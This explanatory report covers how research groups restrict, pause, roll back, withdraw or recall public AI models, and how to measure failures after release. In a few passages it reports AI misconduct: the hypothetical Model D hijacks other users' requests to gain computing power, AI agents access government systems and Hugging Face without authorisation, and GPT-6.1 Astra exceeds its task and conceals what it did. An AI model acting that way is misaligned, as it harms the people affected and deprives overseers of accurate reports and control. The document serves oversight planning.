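# When and how research groups should take down a publicly deployed AI model

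## What a public release consists of and what can be taken down

Research groups in universities and companies often let the public use a new AI model soon after training it. Some host it on a web page where anyone can type in a question, and others publish it as a file to download. Occasionally a group changes its mind, sometimes within days. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and in 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites both as signs that shutdown is a fairly common response when a model malfunctions.

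Taking a model down, in the broad sense, means ending or reducing public access to it by any step, from blocking one kind of question to deleting every file. How much this can achieve depends on what the group released. A release usually has several separate parts, and the group keeps control of some but loses control of others as soon as someone else downloads them.

### The parts of a release

The most visible part is usually the hosted demo, a web page where the public uses a model running on computers the group owns or rents. Visitors send text and get text back but never receive a copy of the model, so the group can end access in minutes by switching the page off. If the group rents the computers, the company that provides them can also shut them off. Visitors keep any text or screenshots they have already saved.

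An application programming interface (API) lets other people's programs use a model that its owner hosts. The owner can cut off one customer or all of them. It can also track what users do and cap how much they generate, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a comparison of ways to release such models. Ending an API does more damage than ending a demo because other people's products stop working. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica came down before anyone had built much on them, and worry that companies will be slower to pull a model that many products rely on.

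Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without its maker. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that users with the right hardware can keep what they downloaded, and that nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine. The maker can delete its own download page, and a hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete the model's entry there. Both steps make the model harder to get, which may be useful, but neither removes copies that people have already downloaded or mirrors, which are copies hosted by someone else.

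The cost of hardware limits who can run downloaded weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware in early 2025 required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even at reduced numerical precision. But a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer, and renting machines is often easier than buying them. A licence can forbid some uses of downloaded weights, but an owner who cannot see how they are used will have trouble enforcing it.

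Code is just as easy to copy. When an owner removes someone's access to a private code repository, GitHub deletes that person's online copies but not those on their computer, according to its page *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* With a public repository, the owner usually cannot tell who has a copy. But anyone who has the code without the weights still has to pay to train the model.

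Deleting a dataset also does not change the models already trained on it. Many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA, draw on the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte text collection that Solaiman and colleagues consider fairly easy to store. A group that deletes a dataset only stops new downloads from its own site.

The paper is the hardest part of a release to remove. Many machine-learning papers first appear on the preprint server arXiv, where authors may withdraw a paper, but this only adds a new version. arXiv considers every public version a permanent part of the scientific record, under its *Submission Version Availability* policy.

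One model can reach the public by several of these routes at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, both through a web interface called DreamStudio and as a direct download. If the company had closed DreamStudio, news reports could have said it had "taken down Stable Diffusion" even though people could still download and run the model.

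### Six ways of taking a model down

People use the terms for these six steps loosely, so it helps to illustrate them all with one invented chatbot, Heron. A university lab releases Heron in January as a hosted demo and an API, and publishes its weights.

In February, users get Heron to recommend drug doses. The lab blocks medical questions and leaves everything else running. This block is a restriction, which means it blocks some users, uses or functions while the model stays available.

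In March the lab's safety classifier, a smaller model that blocks harmful requests to the main model or harmful outputs from it, breaks down. The lab closes the demo and the API on Friday and announces that both will be back on Monday. This is a pause, meaning a temporary stop with a stated intention to return. If the lab had given no date or condition for returning, outsiders would have struggled to tell the pause from a permanent shutdown.

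In May, a new version of Heron agrees with whatever its users tell it, including that they should stop taking their medicine. The lab does a rollback, which means it replaces the new version with the previous one, from April. The public can still use Heron.

In July a journalist shows that Heron can reproduce private home addresses from its training data. Every version does this, so rolling back to an earlier one would not help. The lab closes the demo and the API, deletes the weights from its download page and does not promise to bring the model back. This is a withdrawal, which ends public access through the maker's own channels.

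By then 3,000 people have downloaded the weights, and a clinic has built a copy into its booking system. The lab asks the clinic, every other downloader it can identify, and the hosts of mirrors to delete their copies. This is a recall, an attempt to stop the use of copies or services already delivered to others, and it works only as far as the recipients cooperate.

The next spring the lab retrains Heron on cleaned data and releases it again. Heron runs without trouble for two years, until the lab has a better model and can't afford to run both. Retirement means switching off an older model for reasons such as cost or replacement, rather than failure.

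Retirement can still hurt people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep a chatbot model, draws on software research that recommends warning developers and pointing them to alternatives before an API disappears. It also draws on a study of the closure of the companion chatbot Soulmate AI, in which some users described the loss as a death. Retirement and withdrawal look the same to users and differ only in the reason for them, and a group embarrassed by a failure has a motive to call its withdrawal a retirement.

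### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues divide the same subject by the tool the developer uses. They draw on incident response in cybersecurity and describe five kinds of "deployment corrections."

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do | Form of taking down |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | Restriction |
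| Limits on frequency of access | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model | Restriction |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from training it further | Restriction |
| Limits on use cases | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut the model off from web browsing and other tools, offer only a narrower version | Restriction |
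| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, power off its machines, destroy it and its data, or bar its return until an independent review approves | Pause or withdrawal |

Four of the five tools leave the model up. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have these smaller steps ready because a full shutdown harms customers, and a developer whose only option is a full shutdown may delay acting. Developers can also combine the tools. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company finds that people are using its model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. It limits the number of prompts per hour for everyone except certain customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit some months later.

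O'Brien and colleagues list the removal of dangerous capabilities as one tool, but they add that a common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying ability. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, may regain access to that ability.

The table has no row for recall. The framework covers only models whose developer still controls access, and O'Brien and colleagues call its restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models. The methods are unfinished even for hosted models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections among its unsolved problems.

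### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act gives "withdrawal" and "recall" its own meanings. Under *Article 3*, withdrawal is "any measure" meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from being "made available on the market". Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from deployers who already have it, end its service with them, or make it unusable. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged.

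The law distinguishes between stopping future supply and ending present use, and this matters most for an API. When the Heron lab closes its API in July, new customers can no longer sign up, which fits the Act's definition of withdrawal, and businesses already using Heron lose access, which fits its definition of recall. In the plainer terms of the Heron story, closing the API is only a withdrawal, and the recall begins when the lab writes to the clinic.

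The Act is also narrower in some places. "Making available on the market" means supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a university that closes a purely academic demo may not be withdrawing anything in the legal sense. Private users are not deployers, so asking a hobbyist to delete the weights is not a legal recall. Both definitions also concern an "AI system", while a bare file of weights is closer to what the Act separately calls a "general-purpose AI model". The Act is wider in one respect, because "any measure" can be a step by an importer, a distributor or an authority with the power to order it, whereas only the maker can make a withdrawal in the plain sense.

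### Comparing one case with another

Knowing which form a takedown took does not explain it. Four questions make cases comparable:

1. What triggered the step?
2. Who decided?
3. Does the stated reason fit the evidence?
4. What stayed available afterwards?

The trigger is the event that made the group act, and it can differ from the stated reason, which is the explanation the group published. Suppose the Heron lab announced in July that it was withdrawing the model to protect people's privacy, but its own records showed that it had known about the home addresses since May. Privacy would be a true but incomplete reason, because the lab did not act until after the journalist's article appeared. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) used public documents to study campaigns against harmful algorithms. They suspect that organisations often had further motives they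 did not name, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections.

It matters who decided on a takedown because a research team, a company's executives, a hosting platform and a government can each do different things and answer to different people. Readers can work out what stayed available by checking each part of the release, since a group may close a demo within the hour and leave the weights up for years.

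Even good answers to all four questions will mislead if the cases include only models that were taken down. Suppose 18 of 20 withdrawn chatbots had terrible headlines in their first week, and so did 180 of 200 chatbots that stayed up. The share is 90 percent in both groups, so the headlines made no difference, but someone who looked only at the 20 withdrawn chatbots could easily conclude that bad headlines lead to withdrawal.

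The large majority of models that fail seem to stay up. Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined what followed 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI harms in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025). The party responsible made a public statement in 541 of them (51 percent). Content was removed or a product was recalled in 121 (11 percent), and a product, feature or dataset was discontinued in 47 (4 percent).

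That 4 percent is a rough figure. The incidents include car crashes and fakes that users made with other people's tools, where withdrawing a model was hardly relevant. A language model classified the type of action and was right 87 percent of the time when Xiao and colleagues checked it against human coders. Errors at that rate could substantially change the size of a small category. The repository also depends on news coverage. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified responses across 9,705 incident entries in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* and warn that engineering fixes and retraining mostly happen out of public view. They also used only one article per entry, generally the first one linked, so they could easily have missed a takedown that came weeks later.

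Such counts also miss quiet removals. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), an attempt to map which public models descend from which, identified 33,870 source models and found that 1,612 of them, nearly 5 percent, had been deleted. Models can be deleted for legal or commercial reasons, and probably few of these deletions made the news.

The remedy is to deliberately include systems that stayed in use. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 contested algorithms, of which organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using the rest. The US National Eating Disorders Association dropped its chatbot Tessa, while an algorithm that allocates cash aid in Jordan was still running when they wrote. They chose cases partly because enough public documentation existed, so 24 out of 40 does not estimate how often campaigns succeed. Many of the systems are also government or workplace tools,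 which are very different from a research group's demo. But a set like theirs lets researchers look for what the abandoned systems had in common that the others lacked.

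## Before release: deciding who can take the model down, and on what signs

After a takedown, outsiders ask who made the decision and what triggered it. A group can answer both questions before launch, which also makes a takedown faster. A small academic team has seven things to settle: a named person who can stop the service without anyone else's approval, and a deputy; a tested off switch; a fallback; logs; written thresholds; an end date; and an address for outside reports. These cost little money, but they take attention in the weeks before launch, when the team has the least to spare.

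### The four stages of a response

O'Brien and colleagues set out a process in four stages.

1. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, decides who has authority and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. In monitoring and analysis, it collects test results, usage data, complaints and news reports, separates real incidents from false alarms, and passes the serious ones up.
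3. In execution, it judges how severe the incident is, contains the harm, starts repairing the cause, and tells the authorities and its customers.
4. In recovery and follow-up, it tests the repair, decides whether the model may return, and works out why nobody saw the problem coming.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases involves all four. A company releases Model D, a language model with internet access. A week later, between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 percent of its answers have nothing to do with the questions, and the share rises to 30 percent over the next hour. An automatic limit on unsatisfactory answers closes the API to all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team lead checks the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone or needing to know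 the cause. The team finds out only afterwards that Model D itself was hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

Companies can be slow at the execution stage. In June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got into Australian government systems without authorisation. Young (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that the company became aware of problems in mid-August but notified the affected bodies only between 10 and 24 September. Australia's prime minister complained that the first notice was emailed to a public mailbox. A list of whom to call would have been easy to prepare.

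### Who may stop the model

O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide how to divide the authority to stop a model, but they want the division spelled out in the response plan. One precedent they offer is the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line could pull to halt the line. Amazon has given customer support agents a similar power to withdraw a product after reports of defects.

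A lab of four people can easily do the same. If any of them may close the demo, a mistaken shutdown usually just takes a free web page offline for an evening. The lab should still name one person to be responsible, since four people with equal authority may each wait for someone else, and a deputy for when that person can't be reached. Both need the passwords to take the demo down, because the cloud account may well belong to the doctoral student who set it up.

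It should be harder to restart a model than to take it down. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in COVID-19 vaccine trials, where either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but regulators had to review the restart. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. A small lab could require a second member to agree before the model goes back up.

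### The off switch and the fallback

An off switch that nobody has tried may not work. Many servers run a supervising program that restarts whatever crashes, and it may also restart a model that someone has stopped on purpose. After the public page has closed, people may still be able to reach the model through an old test address or with access keys that the team gave to collaborators. The team can find most of these problems in an afternoon by switching the demo off a few days before launch and trying to use it from outside the university.

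A fallback is whatever users get once the model is off. O'Brien and colleagues care most about customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous, and suggest an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want developers to put the fallback plan into their contracts. A hosted demo that nobody relies on needs only a static page explaining that the model is unavailable. A team that offers an API should keep the previous version on disk and practise loading it, which costs much less than running two models at once.

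Replacing the model with an older version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault. In the Model D story, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could behave the same way.

### Logs, thresholds and outside reports

To find out later why a model gave a harmful answer, the team needs a record of the answer, the prompt, the time, the model's version and settings, any hidden instructions, and the safety classifier's result. Storing this text costs almost nothing, but it creates a privacy risk because people type medical and personal details into chatbots. A university team will probably need to tell visitors that it keeps logs, limit who can read them, set a date for deleting them, and clear all this with its ethics or data protection office. Getting clearance can take weeks, so it is the step to start first.

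A threshold is an observation that the group has agreed in advance, in writing, will trigger a particular step. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds solid evidence that someone is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous-generation model.

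The invented Heron lab could have written a simpler rule: the demo closes the same day if anyone shows that the chatbot gives out a private home address and a member of the lab can reproduce it. Agreeing on three or four such rules might take a team one long meeting. It is worth doing before release because people judge a failure more leniently once they have a launch to protect.

Numerical thresholds need more care. Model D's automatic limit was 3 percent of answers marked unsatisfactory. This was about ten times looser than it looked, because only about a tenth of the faulty answers reached a person who could mark them. Other programs consumed the rest. When 15 percent of all answers were faulty, complaints could therefore cover at most 1.5 percent of answers. They could reach 3 percent only if 30 percent of answers were faulty and every user who saw a faulty answer complained. After release,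 the team also faces the statistical question of how many failures it must see before it can trust the pattern.

A small lab can't staff a monitoring team around the clock the way a large company can. It will probably learn of most failures from strangers, so an email address on the demo page is more useful than an elaborate dashboard. Someone has to read the messages every day, including the many that report nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms teach people to assume every alert is false.

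### A planned end date

The easiest safeguard is to announce at launch when the demo will close. The model then comes down on that date unless someone makes the case for an extension, so closing it doesn't depend on someone deciding to remove it and defending that decision. The date also limits how long an unnoticed fault can do harm, and it spares the team from maintaining a forgotten server after the student who built it has graduated.

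Anthropic did something close to this in May 2024. Its researchers had found a pattern of activity inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they strengthened it until the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer. Anthropic offered "Golden Gate Claude" to the public for a limited time as a research demonstration and took it offline after 24 hours. Users had little time to come to depend on it, and its closure did not look like an admission of failure.

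An end date gives little protection against a model that fails immediately. A one-day limit would have made no difference to Tay, which came down in less than a day. An end date also doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

A team with one day to prepare should name the person who can take the model down and a deputy, test the off switch, set an end date, and put a contact address on the model's page. It should set up logs next, which matter a great deal if the team wants to learn from a failure. An elaborate fallback can wait until someone depends on the model.

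### Why a group with a plan may still not use it

O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks that discourage a developer from restricting its own model. A shutdown can send customers to a competitor. Contracts may promise a minimum uptime, which puts pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model early, so the paper recommends that these contracts include exceptions. Competition makes these risks worse, because a company that pulls a model out of caution may fall behind one that doesn't.

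Most of these pressures are weaker in a university. A free demo has no paying customers and seldom any promise of uptime. But an academic group has other reasons to hesitate, such as a paper under review, a funder who likes the publicity, or a junior researcher whose name is on the project. This is another reason to give the authority to someone whose career does not depend on the launch, if the group has such a person.

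O'Brien and colleagues suggest making response plans binding through voluntary commitments, penalties or law. Existing guidance and company policies are mostly voluntary.

### NIST's framework and the companies' promises

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to have mechanisms ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also asks them to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and to have procedures for decommissioning systems safely. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST added that organisations should set specific criteria for deactivation, review them regularly, and plan how to tell users why a system is being deactivated and what the alternatives are.

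Before launch, a research group can define the model's "intended use" specifically enough to judge its answers against. Advice on drug doses is clearly inconsistent with that use if the demo page describes Heron as a tool for summarising biology papers, but hardly any answer is if the page describes it as a chatbot for any purpose. NIST does not specify how much failure is too much. As O'Brien and colleagues note, it leaves organisations to define "reasonable" risk tolerances where no established guidelines exist.

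AI companies have made more specific promises in their own safety frameworks. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for some subjects. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and use a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, wrote in its 2025 framework that it would temporarily shut a system down completely if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

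These promises offer limited guidance for a university lab. They mostly concern catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, while a research demo is far more likely to insult its users or invent citations. The companies also judge for themselves whether the conditions have been met, and they can change the text. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an unconditional promise to stop training when safeguards lagged. It argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on. O'Brien and colleagues had described this competitive pressure in 2023.

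### How OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can browse the web and operate apps by itself, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the newer model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

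Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, summarises the Journal's account that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Beaumont adds that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. The two faults are worse together, because a user can correct a model that admits to overstepping but may never find out if the model hides it.

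The "bar" in Jain's statement is a release threshold, a result that a model must reach before the group lets the public use it. The launch announcement for the earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests how to express one as a number. After its own agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, when that model ran without the safeguards used in the public product.

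A lab could turn such a result into a rule against releasing any model that oversteps more often than the one it replaces. The rule works only if the lab runs the same tests on every version. It also has to allow for chance, because if one model scores 0 percent, a single overstep would block the next.

The stated reason is specific and unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable. But the company also had other reasons to show restraint that week. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and Australia's prime minister had just made the government breaches public. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address its developer conference, and other AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Outsiders had little information with which to check the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said in the Science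 Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Baronchelli still thought the decision clearly right, and compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Most of the other experts also welcomed it but objected to OpenAI being the only judge. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight, and Young quotes similar views from Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision at all. They have a point, since a company that sets its own threshold can also lower it without telling anyone. An academic lab has the same problem on a smaller scale, and could reduce it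 by showing its thresholds to a colleague outside the project before it runs the tests.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the problem. This warning applies to any successor. OpenAI published its safety report on the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. A good score in that report on the same tests would be weaker evidence of a fix than a good score on tests that nobody had used while repairing the model.

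The public had never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had nothing to take down, although Young's headline describes it as "pulling" the release. Stopping was much easier because no customer had built a product on the model and users still had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost the work it had put in and the benefits of an October launch, but it did not have to notify customers, offer refunds or track down copies. News reports disagreed on whether it had delayed the model or cancelled it. After a release, customers would have needed to know which, because they would plan differently for a pause than for a withdrawal.

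A group that decides this early has only its own tests to go on, and O'Brien and colleagues expect such tests to miss some dangers, including unforeseen misuse and bad interactions with other systems. Whether the standard for release should also apply to withdrawal is a separate question, because people may depend on the model once it is released. If OpenAI had found the same two faults in November, after an October launch, it could probably have gone back to GPT-6 Astra, which was only two months old. A lab releasing its first model has no earlier version to go back to.

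## After release: measuring whether the model is failing

After a research group releases a model, the first sign of trouble is often a screenshot of a terrible answer, which thousands of people may share within hours. The group then needs to know whether the model gives such answers in one conversation out of a hundred or one out of a million. A screenshot can't show this, because it leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

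Suppose people have 20,000 conversations a day with Heron, the invented chatbot, and one in 100,000 contains a vile answer. Heron will then produce one about every five days, and a single user can spread it widely. If the rate were a thousand times higher, Heron would produce 200 vile answers a day, but a newspaper might well print the same four examples. People also crop out the prompts that led to an answer, and some screenshots are fake.

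*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can turn very improbable outputs into eventual certainties. A group with many users should therefore expect screenshots of bad outputs even from a good model. For a few kinds of failure, the possibility is enough to act on. If Heron gives out one real home address, for example, the lab has a problem whatever the rate. For most other failures, the lab needs to know the rate and weigh it against the good the model does.

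### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate how often the model fails is to read a random sample of conversations and count the failures. The lab should write down what counts as a serious failure before anyone starts reading.

Suppose the Heron lab reads 1,500 random conversations and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of finding no serious failures would be (1 − *p*)^1500. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.002, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.2 percent. At any higher rate, the lab would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding none. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this bound: when *n* checks find no failures, it is about 3/*n*.

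A clean audit of 1,500 conversations takes about 50 hours at two minutes each, but it can't rule out a failure rate of 0.2 percent, which is 40 serious failures a day at 20,000 conversations a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the lab would have to read 60,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take 2,000 hours. If it found one failure in the original 1,500, its best estimate would be 13 a day and its upper bound about 63.

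These figures assume that the readers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound after a clean audit doubles to 80 a day. Even experts disagree about what a bad answer is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged replies to people in distress agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people should therefore read some of the same conversations, so that the lab can see how much its measured failure rate depends on the reader.

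### User flags and BlenderBot 3

Flags take a research group much less work than audits, since users report bad responses by clicking a thumbs-down button. But Meta's experience with BlenderBot 3 shows how much flags can miss.

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that could search the web, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Within days it was in the news for antisemitic stereotypes and for doubting that Joe Biden was president (Hearing, 2022, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*). It also told CNN that it was human and had an Asian wife (Thorbecke, 2022, *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*).

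Meta left the demo online. The company had warned at launch that the chatbot might make offensive comments, as Fortune (2022) noted. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, added a statement to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Pineau called the offensive responses "painful" but argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots. According to her statement, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic.

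Users flagged about 286 messages as inappropriate in the first few days. The technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gave an earlier rate of 0.16 percent, but this came from only 9,197 messages, or about 15 flags, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

The main limitation of the 0.11 percent figure is that it covers only what users chose to report. Only 25 percent of participants gave any feedback, and Meta's wording doesn't make clear whether the 260,000 messages include those sent to the rest. The figure also gives an antisemitic conspiracy theory the same weight as a mildly rude remark.

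Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta (2023) later analysed 2.76 million bot messages that users had agreed to share, from the launch to 17 November, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Users had flagged 0.10 percent of them as inappropriate. Paid reviewers, three to a message, read a random sample and judged 1.1 percent inappropriate, eleven times the users' rate. The sample contained roughly 6,200 bot messages, so the reviewers' rate is probably based on about 70 inappropriate messages. That rate is therefore imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

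The flags were also unreliable, since the reviewers rated 46 percent of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate "good". Together, these figures mean that at most about one in twenty inappropriate messages drew a flag that the reviewers would have agreed with.

A group can't correct for this by multiplying its flags by eleven, because the undercount varies. Xu and colleagues separated "adversarial" conversations, in which more than 5 percent of the messages had triggered the safety classifier, from the rest. The reviewers judged 2.4 percent of the bot's messages in the adversarial conversations inappropriate, against 0.59 percent in the others. But users flagged almost the same share in both, 0.104 and 0.099 percent, probably because people who try to provoke offensive messages have little reason to flag them.

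Ordinary users may not click feedback buttons even when they are willing to help. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the same chatbot and then interviewed them. Participants rated their willingness to help research by giving feedback at about 4 out of 5. But giving feedback meant interrupting the conversation, and one participant explained, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." A short question at the end of the chat might collect more feedback.

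Underreporting is also a problem in drug safety, and serious reactions don't seem to be reported more often than others. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review of 37 studies, by Hazell and Shakir, in which the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94 percent. For serious or severe reactions, it was 95 percent.

The choice of unit can also make a rate look small. BlenderBot 3 sent about 12 messages per conversation, so a rate of 1.1 percent of messages averages one inappropriate message every seven or eight conversations. Those messages were probably concentrated in fewer conversations than that, but the per-conversation figure still sounds very different from 0.11 percent.

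Meta's later actions fit its stated reason for keeping the demo up. It released more than 353,000 conversations to other researchers and used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Reviewers rated 94.4 percent of the successor's responses good, against 85.3 percent for the original. Meta had also limited the demo to adults who acknowledged that it could make offensive statements. Keeping it online may well have been right, but the rate of inappropriate responses Meta published that week was about a tenth of what its own later audit found. Reviewers could have checked that rate in the first week by reading a few thousand messages.

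### Outside reports and repeated sampling

A report from a journalist or a stranger is more useful than a flag if it includes the exact prompt, because the group can then try the prompt itself. The group should try it many times, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a dangerous one on another.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, without any jailbreak. An automated judge scored the answers. For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. Most safety tests take only one or a few answers per prompt, which the paper warns may give "a false sense of security".

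The arithmetic from the audit applies here too, although the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for small samples. If someone at the Heron lab tries a reported prompt ten times and gets ten harmless answers, the model could still fail on that prompt up to 26 percent of the time. After 300 harmless answers, that upper limit falls to 1 percent. The lab's rule is to close the demo if a member can reproduce a leaked address, so it should state how many attempts to make. Each attempt also needs to include the earlier turns of the conversation and use the model's original settings.

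Repeated sampling measures how often the model fails on one prompt. To get a failure rate for the whole service, the lab also needs to know how often users send similar prompts. If users ask Heron about a drug dose in one conversation in 500, and Heron recommends a dangerous dose in one in 200 of those, then this failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000. The lab can get the first rate from its logs and the second from repeated sampling.

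### Searching for rare, severe failures

Reading random conversations is a poor way to find a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, since most readers would finish their share without seeing one. The usual alternative is to run a safety classifier over all the logs and have people read the conversations it flags.

Suppose Heron has two such failures a day among 20,000 conversations. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations will flag about 202 a day, of which fewer than two on average will be real failures. One person can read 202 conversations in a day, whereas without the classifier the lab would have to read all 20,000. The lab should also read a random sample of the conversations the classifier didn't flag, to learn what kinds of failure it can't recognise.

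In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. At the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.07 percent would be 350,000 people. These figures measure distress among users, not how well the model responded to it. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates significantly, and that detecting a useful share of real cases meant accepting some false alarms.

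OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it picks because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI acknowledges that neither figure describes ordinary use. A test like this is good for comparing two versions because it covers more hard cases in an afternoon than a small lab might see in a year.

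Plain sampling cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies ways to estimate probabilities down to one in a billion. One approach breaks the event into more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. Some of the experiments use a single-layer model, which is far smaller than any public chatbot, so a lab probably shouldn't rely on such estimates yet.

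### When a rise in incidents is more than chance

A lab also needs to notice when incidents become more frequent. Suppose Heron averages two confirmed incidents a week, and one week it has seven. If incidents occur independently and traffic is steady, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of *k* incidents is e^(−2) × 2^*k* / *k*!. The chance of seven or more is about 0.5 percent, so seven incidents in a given week would be good evidence that something has changed.

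A high weekly incident count is weaker evidence that the model is failing if the lab has been checking all year. If the lab counts the past week's incidents every Monday, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is about 21 percent. If it checks the last seven days every morning, the chance rises to roughly 50 percent, because daily checks catch clusters that Monday counts would split. For example, seven incidents between a Thursday and the following Wednesday would be divided between two Monday counts, but one of the daily checks would include them all. Drug regulators have the same problem when they repeatedly test safety data as they arrive. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes one solution, which is to plan the number of checks in advance and set a stricter threshold to allow for them.

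Another solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It lets the lab check as often as it likes. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a version for counts of adverse events, which works the same way for chatbot incidents.

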